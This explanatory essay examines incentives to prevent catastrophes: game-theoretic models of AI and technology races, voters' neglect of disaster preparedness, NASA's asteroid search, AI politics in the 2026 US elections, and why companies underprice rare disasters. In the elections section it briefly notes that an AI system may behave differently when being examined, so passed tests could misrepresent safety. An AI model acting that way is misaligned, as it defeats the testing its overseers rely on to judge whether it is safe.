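Suppose two states could each develop a powerful but dangerous technology, and each chooses either to race or to show restraint. If only one races, there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster that ruins both. If both race, the chance is 20 percent. Each state values the disaster at −100, losing to its rival at −30, mutual restraint at 0 and winning at +10. If both race and avoid disaster, each has an even chance of winning.

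A state that races alone can expect

0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 10 = −1,

which is worse than 0, so a state that expects its rival to hold back will hold back too. But if the rival races, restraint yields

0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × (−30) = −37,

while racing yields

0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × (½ × 10 + ½ × (−30)) = −28.

Racing is now the better choice, even though it doubles the chance of disaster.

If the prize for winning is 20 instead of 10, a state that races alone gets +8. Each state then does better by racing, whatever its rival does.

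| This state | Its rival | Result with a prize of 10 | Result with a prize of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains | Restrains | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Restrains | −1 | +8 |
| Restrains | Races | −37 | −37 |
| Races | Races | −28 | −24 |

With the smaller prize, the states face what Katzke and Futerman (2024) call a trust dilemma. Neither gains by breaking a mutual restraint, so each needs only assurance that the other is keeping to it, which reliable inspectors could provide. With the larger prize, they face a prisoner's dilemma, which *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from August 2026, defines as a game in which defecting is the dominant strategy although both players would prefer to cooperate. A state would still race even if it knew for certain that its rival was holding back, so trust doesn't help and the payoffs have to change.

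The trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the prize exceeds about 11.1, and nobody can measure the value of beating a rival that precisely. So two advisers could agree about the danger and still disagree about whether an inspection treaty would be enough.

### Racing out of fear

Even the trust dilemma demands a lot of trust. If q is the chance that the rival restrains itself, restraint is the better choice only when

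−37(1 − q) > −q − 28(1 − q),

which means that q must be above 90 percent. A government that is 85 percent sure of its rival's restraint will race. If the rival suspects this, it will race too, and both will think that events have proved them right.

Political scientists call the wider problem the security dilemma, which Robert Jervis analysed in a well-known 1978 article. A state that tries to make itself safer can make its rival less safe, and the rival then responds. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, note that this is especially likely when nobody can tell defensive capabilities from offensive ones. For example, a laboratory that grows dangerous germs to test vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons.

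Some experimental evidence suggests that people in a race respond more to their rival than to the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved a player one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised the risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Players facing 90 percent chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60 percent. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one, which multiplied the odds by about 1.8. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks.

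The setback hit only the player who had taken the risks, so the experiment doesn't show how people treat the risk of a shared disaster. The researchers also looked for these patterns only after their original hypotheses had failed. And the game rewarded recklessness heavily, since two unsafe players each earned 2 points a round and two safe players only 1. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats the race with language models, whose policies were more extreme than people's.

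### How bad the disaster has to be

The self-interest argument relies on the disaster being terrible enough to stop people. In the game with a prize of 10, a state does better by racing if the disaster's harm is below 90, even when its rival holds back. Between 90 and 190, it does best to match its rival. Above 190, it does best to hold back even when its rival races.

In several recent models, rivals may race even though both fear a disaster. Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation between two countries becomes more stable once they think the drawbacks of hurrying outweigh the advantage of being first, although they may still hurry. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that racing towards superintelligence carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. In their model, both states race if they are nearly level and their fear of catastrophe is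 modest. If they fear it more, the outcome depends on trust, and if they fear it enough, both pause out of self-interest.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time, and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a danger arises only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. Suppose that a year of racing raises a firm's own profits by about 10 percent and lowers its rival's by about 5 percent, and that safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. If the hazard rate is constant once technology has outrun safety, their formulas give two cutoffs:

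(1 − 0.5) × (0.10 − 0.05) = 2.5 percent a year

(1 − 0.5) × 0.10 = 5 percent a year.

The lower cutoff is the extra growth in profits that both firms get by racing together. Below it, they cannot sustain restraint. The upper cutoff is the growth that one firm gives up by slowing down while its rival races. Above it, a race is not stable, because either firm would gain by slowing down for a while. Between the cutoffs, the firms may race or restrain themselves, depending on what each expects the other to do.

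These risks are large: at 2.5 percent a year, the chance of disaster within ten years is about 22 percent. If progress were three times as profitable, the lower cutoff would be 7.5 percent a year. But Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms care only about losing their profits, and restraint would be easier if the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) reaches the much bleaker conclusion that a disaster everyone shares doesn't deter racing, however bad it is. A small change to the two-state game shows why. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10 percent whether one state races or both do, and let D be the harm the disaster does to each state. Against a racing rival, restraint yields −0.1D − 27 and racing yields −0.1D − 9. Both payoffs include the same expected loss from disaster, so racing is better by 18 points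 whether D is 100 or a million. Tan calls the conditions in which rational players race even though they expect to lose by it the "suicide region".

The two conclusions differ mainly because Tan starts with a race already under way and assumes the rival will keep rushing. In the altered game, racing alone still yields −1 and mutual restraint still yields 0, so the states could stay out of a race they hadn't yet begun. Tan's argument shows that fear gives neither side a reason to quit the race while the other continues. In a nuclear standoff, a leader who decides not to attack removes one cause of the disaster, whereas in Tan's race the rival will create the same danger anyway.

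People disagree about which of these games the race for advanced AI resembles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the race isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because racing raises several risks, may bring less advantage than its supporters expect, and makes opponents more likely to race. Roussel and colleagues think fear of losing control of AI is growing, based on open letters and opinion polls. That is weak evidence about how governments will behave, since the people who answer polls don't decide whether to race. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Their answers fit a trust dilemma, though it is easy to support a pause that nobody expects to happen.

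### More teams, more enmity, more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that much of this research builds on. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so cutting safety can make up for a lack of skill. The winner's project succeeds with probability s; otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

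Suppose no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because the rival's project would have been equally safe. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s × e / µ = 1/n, or s = µ / (e × n).

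In the model, each team's safety level, s, equals µ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and µ is how much capability matters relative to risk-taking. At s = 1, the teams take full precautions. With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams are completely safe, but five teams choose s = 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity between the five raises s to 0.8 and lowers the chance of disaster to 20 percent.

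Disaster becomes more likely as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. For two teams with µ = 2 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is zero when no team knows any team's capability, 33 percent when each knows only its own, and 42 percent when both know both. A team that learns it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind does the same. Extra teams usually add danger, but Armstrong and colleagues found that they can make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because the weak teams that take risks seldom win.

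The result about information depends on the details of the model. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that learning about a rival can make a race safer or more dangerous. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they discover they are close. In this model, public information is usually less dangerous than private information, except when a small lead makes victory nearly certain. The result about enmity is more robust and probably more important. Few leaders would say that a rival's victory is as bad as everyone's death, though the Cold War slogan "better dead than red" suggests that some people felt that way.

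### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

In the two-state game with a prize of 10, suppose engineers make the technology a fifth safer, so that each racing state adds an 8 percent risk of disaster instead of 10. Racing alone now yields

0.08 × (−100) + 0.92 × 10 = +1.2.

The engineers reduced the danger, but what remains no longer deters either state. Both had been restraining themselves and will now race, which raises the chance of disaster from zero to 16 percent.

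*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, examines this effect, known as risk compensation, in a race during which states learn more about a technology. At each stage they can wait, use the most powerful version they can build, or use a weaker one that they understand better. In one example with fairly low enmity, both the leader and the laggard use their most powerful version if its risk of causing a disaster is below about 17 percent. Above that level the laggard is willing to wait, and above about 20 percent the leader is too. Reducing the risk from 21 percent to 16 percent can therefore make a disaster more likely over the whole race.

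Large safety improvements still help, because once states use the powerful version anyway, reducing its risk further makes everyone safer. Bitter enemies reach that point sooner because they have less restraint to lose. Stafford and his co-authors suggest that researchers might sometimes hold back small advances in the safety of powerful weapons until they add up to a large one, or make a weaker version safer so that states choose it instead. To follow this advice, researchers would need to know what rivals would do at each level of risk, and they seldom do. If the rivals were going to race regardless, withholding a safety measure would certainly do harm.

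### One best effort or the weakest participant

The economist Scott Barrett, in his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*, sorts global public goods partly by whose effort counts. Some depend on the single best effort. For example, one country with a good enough rocket could deflect an asteroid heading for Earth and protect everyone. A rich country would gladly pay for this alone, so self-interest works well. Other goods depend on the weakest participant. Smallpox was eradicated only after Somalia, the last country with cases, stopped its spread in 1977. Richer countries helped the poorest ones partly for their own sake, because until then a traveller could still bring the virus in.

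Inventing a vaccine or a method for controlling AI depends largely on the single best effort, provided that others then use the result. Restraint is much more like a weakest-link good, which depends on whoever contributes least. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that the danger depends only on the most advanced firm, so one firm that continues can undo the restraint of all the others. If twenty states could each build a dangerous technology, and each had an independent 95 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all twenty would hold back would be 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. Paying the weakest participant to cooperate is also harder than it was with smallpox, because a state that races may be rich and may want to win more than it wants the money.

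### What might hold rivals back

A leader with a wide margin can afford to be careful. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when everyone can see everyone's capability, a team that trails by Δ can win only by going Δ below the leader's safety level s. It would then succeed with probability s − Δ, whereas letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). These are equal when

s = Δ/e,

so that is as much safety as the leader can afford. With enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 still leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 allows full precautions.

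But a lead can also make a race more dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that hates its rival and is behind but can still win may gamble on technology it barely understands. It would be more careful if it caught up. When the rivals are less hostile or the one behind has little hope of winning, a gap is safer than a tie. An outsider therefore can't count on making a race safer by helping whoever is ahead.

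Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can punish a breach. In the game with a prize of 20, a state that races secretly gains 8 if its rival notices too late. If the rival notices in time to race as well, the cheat gets −24. With a chance d of being noticed in time, cheating pays only if

8(1 − d) − 24d > 0,

so a detection chance above 25 percent is enough to deter it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can likewise sustain restraint by threatening to race forever after any breach, as long as both prefer permanent restraint to a permanent race.

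The threat works only if the rival can respond before the race is decided. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose new systems stay hidden until they deploy them. With the profits assumed above and a discount rate of 8 percent, firms would still hold back at a hazard rate of 3 percent a year if this delay were under about four years. At 2.6 percent, the delay could be no longer than about nine months. If one sudden advance could settle the race, the rival would have no later chance to punish the firm that made it.

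Side payments can change the prize. If the winner had to give the loser 9 of its 20 points, racing alone would yield slightly less than 0, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a trust dilemma. If the winner had to give up 15, restraint would be the best choice even if the rival raced. Tan proposes sharing the prize in this way and making developers legally liable for harm. Liability might restrain a company, but a court could not easily impose it on a great power, and nobody could collect damages after an extinction.

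*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the leader first shares other technical knowledge with the laggard, and in return the laggard gives up one dangerous kind of technology. The laggard must benefit from the deal. According to Hatz, one explanation for the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, is that Moscow saw it as a way to preserve American dominance.

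Rivals can also make losing less frightening. In the game with a prize of 10, if the loser lost 10 points instead of 30, restraint against a racing rival would yield −19, slightly better than the −20 from racing. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how a leading state might signal that it would not use a decisive advantage to violate another state's sovereignty, so that the other state has less reason to attack first. A leader can easily promise this before it wins, so a worried rival would want the leader to make a concession it couldn't reverse.

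Most of these arrangements depend on inspection. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that a country will accept verification only if the burden is no greater than what it gains from cooperating. In the two-state game, that gain is 28 points with the smaller prize and 24 with the larger, so costly or intrusive inspections could still be worthwhile. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests judging an agreement by how much the first state to break it would improve its chance of winning. An agreement would do badly on that test if it let both sides build everything they needed for a race and only had them promise not to start it.

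Faster detection doesn't always help rivals stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm suspects that its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop. When detection is slow, a firm loses a lot by waiting to see whether its rival has stopped, so two moderately trusting firms may both stop on an agreed date. Faster detection reduces that loss, and each firm may then keep going until the other stops. A firm gains by stopping first only when detection is faster still, because a sensible rival will then follow almost at once.

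What the inspectors report also matters. Confirmation that a rival has stopped is reassuring, but a detailed account of the rival's progress may reveal that the race is close, and in several of these models states cut back most on safety when it is. Negotiators might therefore prefer inspectors who report only whether each side is keeping the agreement, if both governments are willing to trust a verdict without seeing the evidence.

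## Whether officials gain by preventing disasters

Rivalry between countries cannot explain why governments neglect flood protection, because no foreign power gains when a town builds a flood wall. Yet many towns don't build one until after a flood, even though a flood could kill their leaders too.

Suppose a mayor has $10 million, enough either to build a flood wall or to repave the main roads, and the river has a 1 percent chance of flooding the town each year. There is a 96 percent chance that no flood comes during a four-year term. If the mayor builds the wall, voters will probably spend those four years with bad roads and a wall that hasn't been needed. If a flood comes ten years later, the wall may save the town, but somebody else will probably be mayor by then, and people whose houses stayed dry won't know how much damage the wall prevented. If the mayor repaves the roads and the town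 does flood, the mayor can still win credit by handing out emergency money on television.

A politician who fails to prevent a flood may lose the next election, but no voters would be left after an extinction to punish the politicians who failed to prevent it. Voters can give politicians a reason to prevent extinction, beyond the ordinary fear of dying, only by rewarding precautions in advance.

### What voters reward

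Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward precautions. They gathered data on votes, disaster damage and federal spending in the country's 3,141 counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They then compared each county with itself across elections and adjusted for whatever affected the whole country in a given year, so neither a county's lasting loyalty to one party nor a national boom could produce the result.

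Disaster relief won votes for the president's party, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person over the three years before an election, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. On average, each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief.

But preparedness did reduce damage. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1 percent more on it over two election cycles, which cost about $6.7 million, cut damage in the next cycle by 0.105 percent. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million, and each dollar saved

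$49.4 million / $6.7 million = $7.37.

Flood defences also protect people in later cycles, though they wear out. Healy and Malhotra put the total saving at about $15 per dollar spent, allowing for 4 percent interest and 6 percent wear a year. Given the usual margin of error, the saving in a single cycle could be anywhere between about $1.60 and $13, but even the lowest figure is more than the dollar spent. The estimate is also an average over projects that the government chose to fund, and further projects might do less good.

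Federal spending followed the same pattern as the votes. Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Before the 1988 election it spent 28 cents on preparedness for each dollar of relief. Before the 2004 election it spent 5 cents, even counting grants to fire departments that were mostly a response to terrorism.

Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for the voters' behaviour. Prevention projects won no votes even when they started and finished within one term, so the problem wasn't that the benefits arrive after the president has left. Unusually large projects won no votes either. Relief spending won votes when it was paid directly to individuals, but not when it was spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris. So voters may be favouring payments to individuals over public goods, rather than relief over prevention.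 This is discouraging for anyone who wants governments to prevent extinction, because protection from extinction is always a public good.

In an article for Good Authority, Malhotra used the same results to explain why the United States was so badly equipped for a pandemic.

### Whether voters want prevention

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) think that researchers have blamed voters unfairly. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 percent said the government should put spending on disaster prevention first, and only 20 percent said relief. They also described to respondents imaginary governors who had either raised disaster spending, funded by higher taxes and cuts elsewhere, or left it unchanged. Raising spending on prevention won a governor 3.3 times as much extra support as raising spending on relief. Voters also approved 9 of the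 11 state referendums on disaster prevention held between 1990 and 2022 that Gilens and colleagues found, a slightly higher share than for referendums in general.

Both studies could be right. People in the survey knew what the governor had done because the questionnaire described it, but voters outside a survey rarely hear about a new storm drain. Officials may also misjudge the public. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than about preparedness. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* describes a national survey experiment in which members of the public were equally interested in both.

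If so, politicians could win votes by preparing for disasters and advertising it. But people can support prevention in a survey without giving anything up, and there were only 11 referendums, some of which followed a recent disaster. The county results are better evidence of what an official can expect from voters today, while the survey suggests how voters might respond if the official made prevention as visible as relief.

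*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) gives a reason why even well-informed voters might not reward officials for preventing disasters. In its model, voters don't know politicians' motives. They are fully rational and certain that officials spend too little on prevention, yet they re-elect those officials and would punish one who spent more.

That sounds absurd, but an invented example shows how distrust can produce it. Suppose a fifth of governors are corrupt. Honest governors want to build a flood wall only when the state needs one, which is 30 percent of the time. Corrupt governors always build one, because the contractor bribes them. Voters can't judge whether a wall is necessary. When they see one going up, the chance that their governor is corrupt rises from 20 percent to

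0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 45 percent.

An untested challenger has only a 20 percent chance of being corrupt, so voters do better to elect one. Honest governors who want to keep their jobs then stop building walls, including necessary ones, which makes any new wall look even more suspicious. The voters know that some useful walls are not being built but still have no reason to vote differently.

These voters need someone they trust, perhaps an independent engineer, to check whether the wall is necessary. Telling them more about floods would not help. It is much harder to find someone they can trust to check precautions against AI or engineered pathogens, because experts disagree about the danger and there is no record of which precautions work.

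### Dangers that nobody remembers

Floods happen often enough for people to learn from them, but the rarest catastrophes do not, and Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, thinks this makes them a separate problem. When people overuse a fishery or a forest, the catch shrinks or the price of timber rises, and communities often respond with rules before the resource is gone. But an extreme catastrophe may strike without any such warning, Wiener wrote in a 2005 review of *Catastrophe*, a book by the judge Richard Posner. He called this problem the "tragedy of the uncommons".

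Wiener (2016) developed the idea in *The tragedy of the uncommons* and later gave a lecture on it. The summary in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* lists three causes of neglect. People judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, so they overlook disasters that have never happened. Their concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of possible victims. And the threat of punishment loses its force if the disaster would also destroy whoever might impose it.

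Wiener adds that experts are more alarmed than the public about rare catastrophes, whereas the public is usually more alarmed after a familiar kind of accident. An elected official therefore hears warnings of rare catastrophes from a few specialists and very little from voters.

On the other side, Wiener's review mentions psychologists who found that people sometimes exaggerate rare dangers if they dread them enough. He also warns that precautions can cause disasters of their own. For example, a failed attempt to deflect an asteroid might break it into several pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth.

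An official who takes precautions can be blamed for them. In 1976 the US government vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu that health officials feared would become a pandemic. The pandemic never came, several hundred vaccinated people developed a paralysing nerve disease, and the director of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job. He would probably have kept it if he had done nothing. Vaccination may still have been a reasonable gamble given what he knew, but the public could see only the harm it had done.

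### How policymakers describe their own incentives

*Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) reports interviews with 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy, including the United Nations policy lead who said that measures taken once a crisis had begun would come too late. The interviews took place from late 2019 into 2020, some just before Covid-19 began and others just after.

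Many of the 16 thought that existing protection was inadequate and that only a disaster would improve it. In late 2019 a senior government adviser compared pandemics with terrorism, which the United States took seriously only after September 2001. "Something's going to happen, and then it's going to be obvious," the adviser said.

Several of them blamed incentives. The same adviser, an epidemiologist, said public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because governments treat each emergency as a freak event. A civil servant at an international body said staff at the World Bank and the World Health Organization have little incentive to look at risk, and instead respond to instructions from member states, the day's news and other agencies competing for their budgets. The UN policy lead pointed out that if Britain or the United States makes something every country needs in a crisis,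 its politicians will have to serve their own citizens first.

Another interviewee put more of the blame on lack of time, comparing lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs". This explanation is more hopeful, because one person can sometimes make up for lawmakers' lack of time. An interviewee who lobbied legislators described persuading a senior aide to a member of Congress that a catastrophic risk deserved more attention. Together they changed a few words in a directive, and a significant sum went to ethics research on the subject. The interviewee said the member neither cared about the issue nor understood it, so the funding depended on an aide with some spare attention rather than on the member's incentives.

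Nathan and Hyams found their interviewees partly through personal contacts and don't claim that this group represents all policymakers. Officials may also find it more comfortable to blame the system than their own choices. But the interviews fit the voting studies well, since officials have little reason to find time to prepare for disasters if voters don't reward them for it.

### People who profit from a danger

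Some writers suspect that officials neglect certain dangers because powerful people benefit from them. Gittings (2021) makes this case about nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics in *Hiding in Plain Sight*. Gittings, a journalist who campaigned against nuclear weapons in his youth, blames military and political elites, their doctrines and the industries that support them.

As evidence, he cites the doctrine of the nuclear powers, which all say they want disarmament but follow a policy of deterrence that always gives them a reason to wait. The British defence ministry, for example, says Britain needs nuclear weapons against extreme threats that might emerge decades from now, and nobody can rule out such threats.

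He also reports that American defence-related industries gave more than $27 million to the two main parties in 2019 and 2020. The Dutch peace organisation PAX calculated in 2018 that governments had contracts worth at least $116 billion for maintaining and developing nuclear weapons. Fossil fuel companies and their allies gave about $87 million to Donald Trump's side in the 2020 presidential election. With pandemics, the problem was that vaccines brought too little profit. They made up at most 3 percent of a drug market worth over $1 trillion, and work on a vaccine for SARS, a relative of Covid-19, faded once the 2003 outbreak ended.

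These figures show that some companies would lose a lot of money if governments disarmed or stopped burning coal. They don't show that the donations changed any policy, and a company that gives to both parties may only be paying for access to politicians. They also don't show that anyone wants a disaster, because a missile manufacturer gets paid even if its missiles are never launched.

The usual reply is that the same institutions also pay for safety, and they do. From 1991 the US Defense Department spent heavily on dismantling former Soviet missiles and guarding the nuclear material left behind. In 2013 its research agency gave Moderna up to $25 million to develop the kind of vaccine that the company later used against Covid-19. But neither programme required the American armed forces to give up their own weapons. Institutions seem readier to pay for safety when it doesn't restrict their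 main work, so these examples are only weak evidence that they would accept such restrictions.

### Why Congress looked for asteroids

Officials have dealt fairly well with asteroids, a danger from which almost nobody profits. In July 1994, astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks as wide as the Earth. That year Congress told NASA, the American space agency, to plan how to find, within ten years, at least 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids and comets a kilometre or more across. An object that size could cause a global catastrophe. NASA reached the target a few years later than Congress had wanted. As late as 2009, it was spending only about $4 million a year on the search.

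In 2005 Congress gave NASA until 2020 to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across, which could destroy a city or a region. By April 2025 NASA had found about 45 percent, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). Many of these objects are dark and hard to see from the ground, so NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to detect their heat. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* (2025) reports that the telescope should reach the 90 percent target within 10 to 12 years of starting work. Without it, the search would take at least 30 years.

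The telescope costs far more than the first search did. NASA put its development alone at $1.2 billion. According to the Inspector General, a shortage of funds forced NASA to revise its plans in 2022, which delayed the launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised the estimated total from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. NASA has since moved the planned launch up to late 2027. In a letter, US senators asked for at least $320 million for the project in the 2026 budget.

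Several things made the first search easy to support. No industry had to give anything up, and the money went to American observatories and laboratories. One country could do the work alone, without a treaty. Astronomers could calculate orbits decades ahead, so experts had little room to disagree about whether a particular object was dangerous.

The search also avoids the mayor's problem with the flood wall, because officials can point to what it has found even if nothing ever hits the Earth. Between September 2014 and April 2025, astronomers found more than 26,000 near-Earth objects, which any member of Congress who voted for the funding can mention in a speech. Voters also support the search. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60 percent of Americans said that monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, a larger share than for any other task on the list.

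Even so, in May 2025 one full-time civil servant was running NASA's planetary defence office, with help from one contractor. That month the White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 47 percent. Interest also rises and falls with the news, and it revived in early 2025 when the asteroid 2024 YR4 briefly seemed to have more than a 1 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Popularity and the lack of opponents were enough to get a cheap search funded, but they haven't guaranteed steady funding for an expensive one.

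### AI in the 2026 elections

Precautions against AI are harder to support, because they might require rich companies to slow down or sell less. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm, a16z, and the president of OpenAI, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a new campaign group that favours light regulation and started with more than $100 million in commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. So the industry was paying for both sides, though not equally. The rules Anthropic supported would bind Anthropic too, although a cynic could say it wanted them because they would burden its rivals more.

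In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly despite having more money, and that the pro-safety groups had done well. It also judged that AI had decided few votes, apart from some local races and ballot measures. The results are therefore weak evidence that voters punished anyone for opposing safety, but stronger evidence that a candidate can win despite the industry's opposition, which matters to politicians who had feared it.

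President Trump changed what he said about AI during the same campaign. In September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under his director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. But on 19 November, after the election, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg, though he also said that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management.

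Dismissing the danger had plausibly become politically risky, but opposing strict rules had not yet. A task force is visible and quick to announce, and it takes nothing away from any company. Private briefings may also have changed the president's mind, and we can't tell from his public statements whether he was responding to them or to political pressure. Voters have only limited influence over him now, since he can't stand for a third term and they can punish only his party.

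Public concern gives officials a reason to act on AI, but mostly on dangers other than extinction. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, found that candidates of both parties were talking about lost jobs, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres. Voters can already see these harms in their own homes. A Congress that lowered electricity bills and kept children away from chatbots could satisfy most of those voters without making a catastrophe less likely.

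The same concern could still help indirectly. According to Transformer, the election had made strong AI legislation much more likely, and a law that voters wanted for their children's sake might also require companies to test their most powerful systems before release. Such a law would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. If it passed, officials could count the systems tested and the faults found, as they count asteroids. But unlike an asteroid, an AI system may behave differently when it is being examined, so a long list of passed tests could win votes without showing that the systems were safe.

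## Whether companies gain by making dangerous technology safe

Politicians rarely win votes for preventing a disaster, but companies earn money from products that work safely. An airline whose planes crash loses customers, and a carmaker can charge more for a car that protects its driver. If the same were true of technologies that could cause a catastrophe, companies would control the danger for profit, and people would not have to rely on their leaders' fear of dying.

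### What customers, rivals and staff can do

For many faults in AI, customers push companies towards safety. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact. Banks hesitate to use an unreliable system for their core work, so a company that solved the problem would win a lot of business. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks safety and quality are hard to tell apart in accidents of this kind.

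Customers put much less pressure on companies to prevent very rare accidents. Suppose one AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year and its rival has a 1 in 10,000 chance. A customer can't discover this difference by using the two systems. Even a customer who knew about it would have little reason to pay extra for the safer system, because a catastrophe caused by the other one would hurt them just as much.

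Trout cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. When the question's examples of safety research included work on common faults such as biased decisions, about the same share wanted higher priority, but fewer chose "much more". Trout infers that companies neglect catastrophic risks most. The survey is weak evidence for that because it measured what researchers wanted, not what companies spent.

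An accident also damages a company's reputation, and often its rivals' too. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry. Its members realised they were "hostages of each other". When the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer and embarrassing evidence began to come out, other owners pressed the two to settle. The industry also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and grades them. Trout considers it unusually effective and reports that it once got a utility's chief executive dismissed.

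But the owners set up INPO only after the accident. A shared reputation also has the same weakness as the shared lake, because a careless company bears only part of the loss when the whole industry loses business. And losing its reputation would not punish a company if the disaster left no customers.

Employees can refuse dangerous work, and good AI researchers are hard to replace. More than 700 OpenAI employees showed their power in November 2023 when they threatened to quit, but they were demanding the return of Sam Altman, whom the board had just dismissed as chief executive, rather than more caution. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist who wrote a free-market textbook, argues that even a worker who expects AI to kill everyone can justify staying, because the company would hire somebody almost as good as a replacement.

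Fear of regulation can push companies to be safer before any disaster happens. The American nuclear regulator can revoke a plant's licence, and some scholars think INPO works only because stricter rules remain a constant threat. But companies can lobby against rules, and a start-up that is losing money may worry more about falling behind. Its investors may then leave within a year or two, long before a regulator or a catastrophe would have ruined it.

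A commenter on the economist's essay asked why the chief executive doesn't stop. A worker can't protect themselves by quitting, but someone who controls a whole company's resources might be able to protect themselves by stopping. Part of the answer is that a rival may go ahead anyway. Another part is that people make mistakes. Even if every developer cared only about humanity's welfare, one could wrongly judge a disastrous system safe and release it, and this becomes more likely as the number of developers grows. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

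### The judgment-proof problem

Courts can make companies pay for the harm they do, which turns an externality into a cost for the company. This works only if the company has the money. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when its assets are too small to cover what a court might order it to pay. If a company worth $100 billion builds technology that could do $10 trillion of damage, the most it can lose is $100 billion, one hundredth of the harm.

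Suppose the chance of this disaster is 1 percent. The expected damage to society is

0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion,

but the expected loss to the company is

0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion.

A precaution that removed the danger for $5 billion would be worth twenty times that much to society, but the company would lose $4 billion by taking it.

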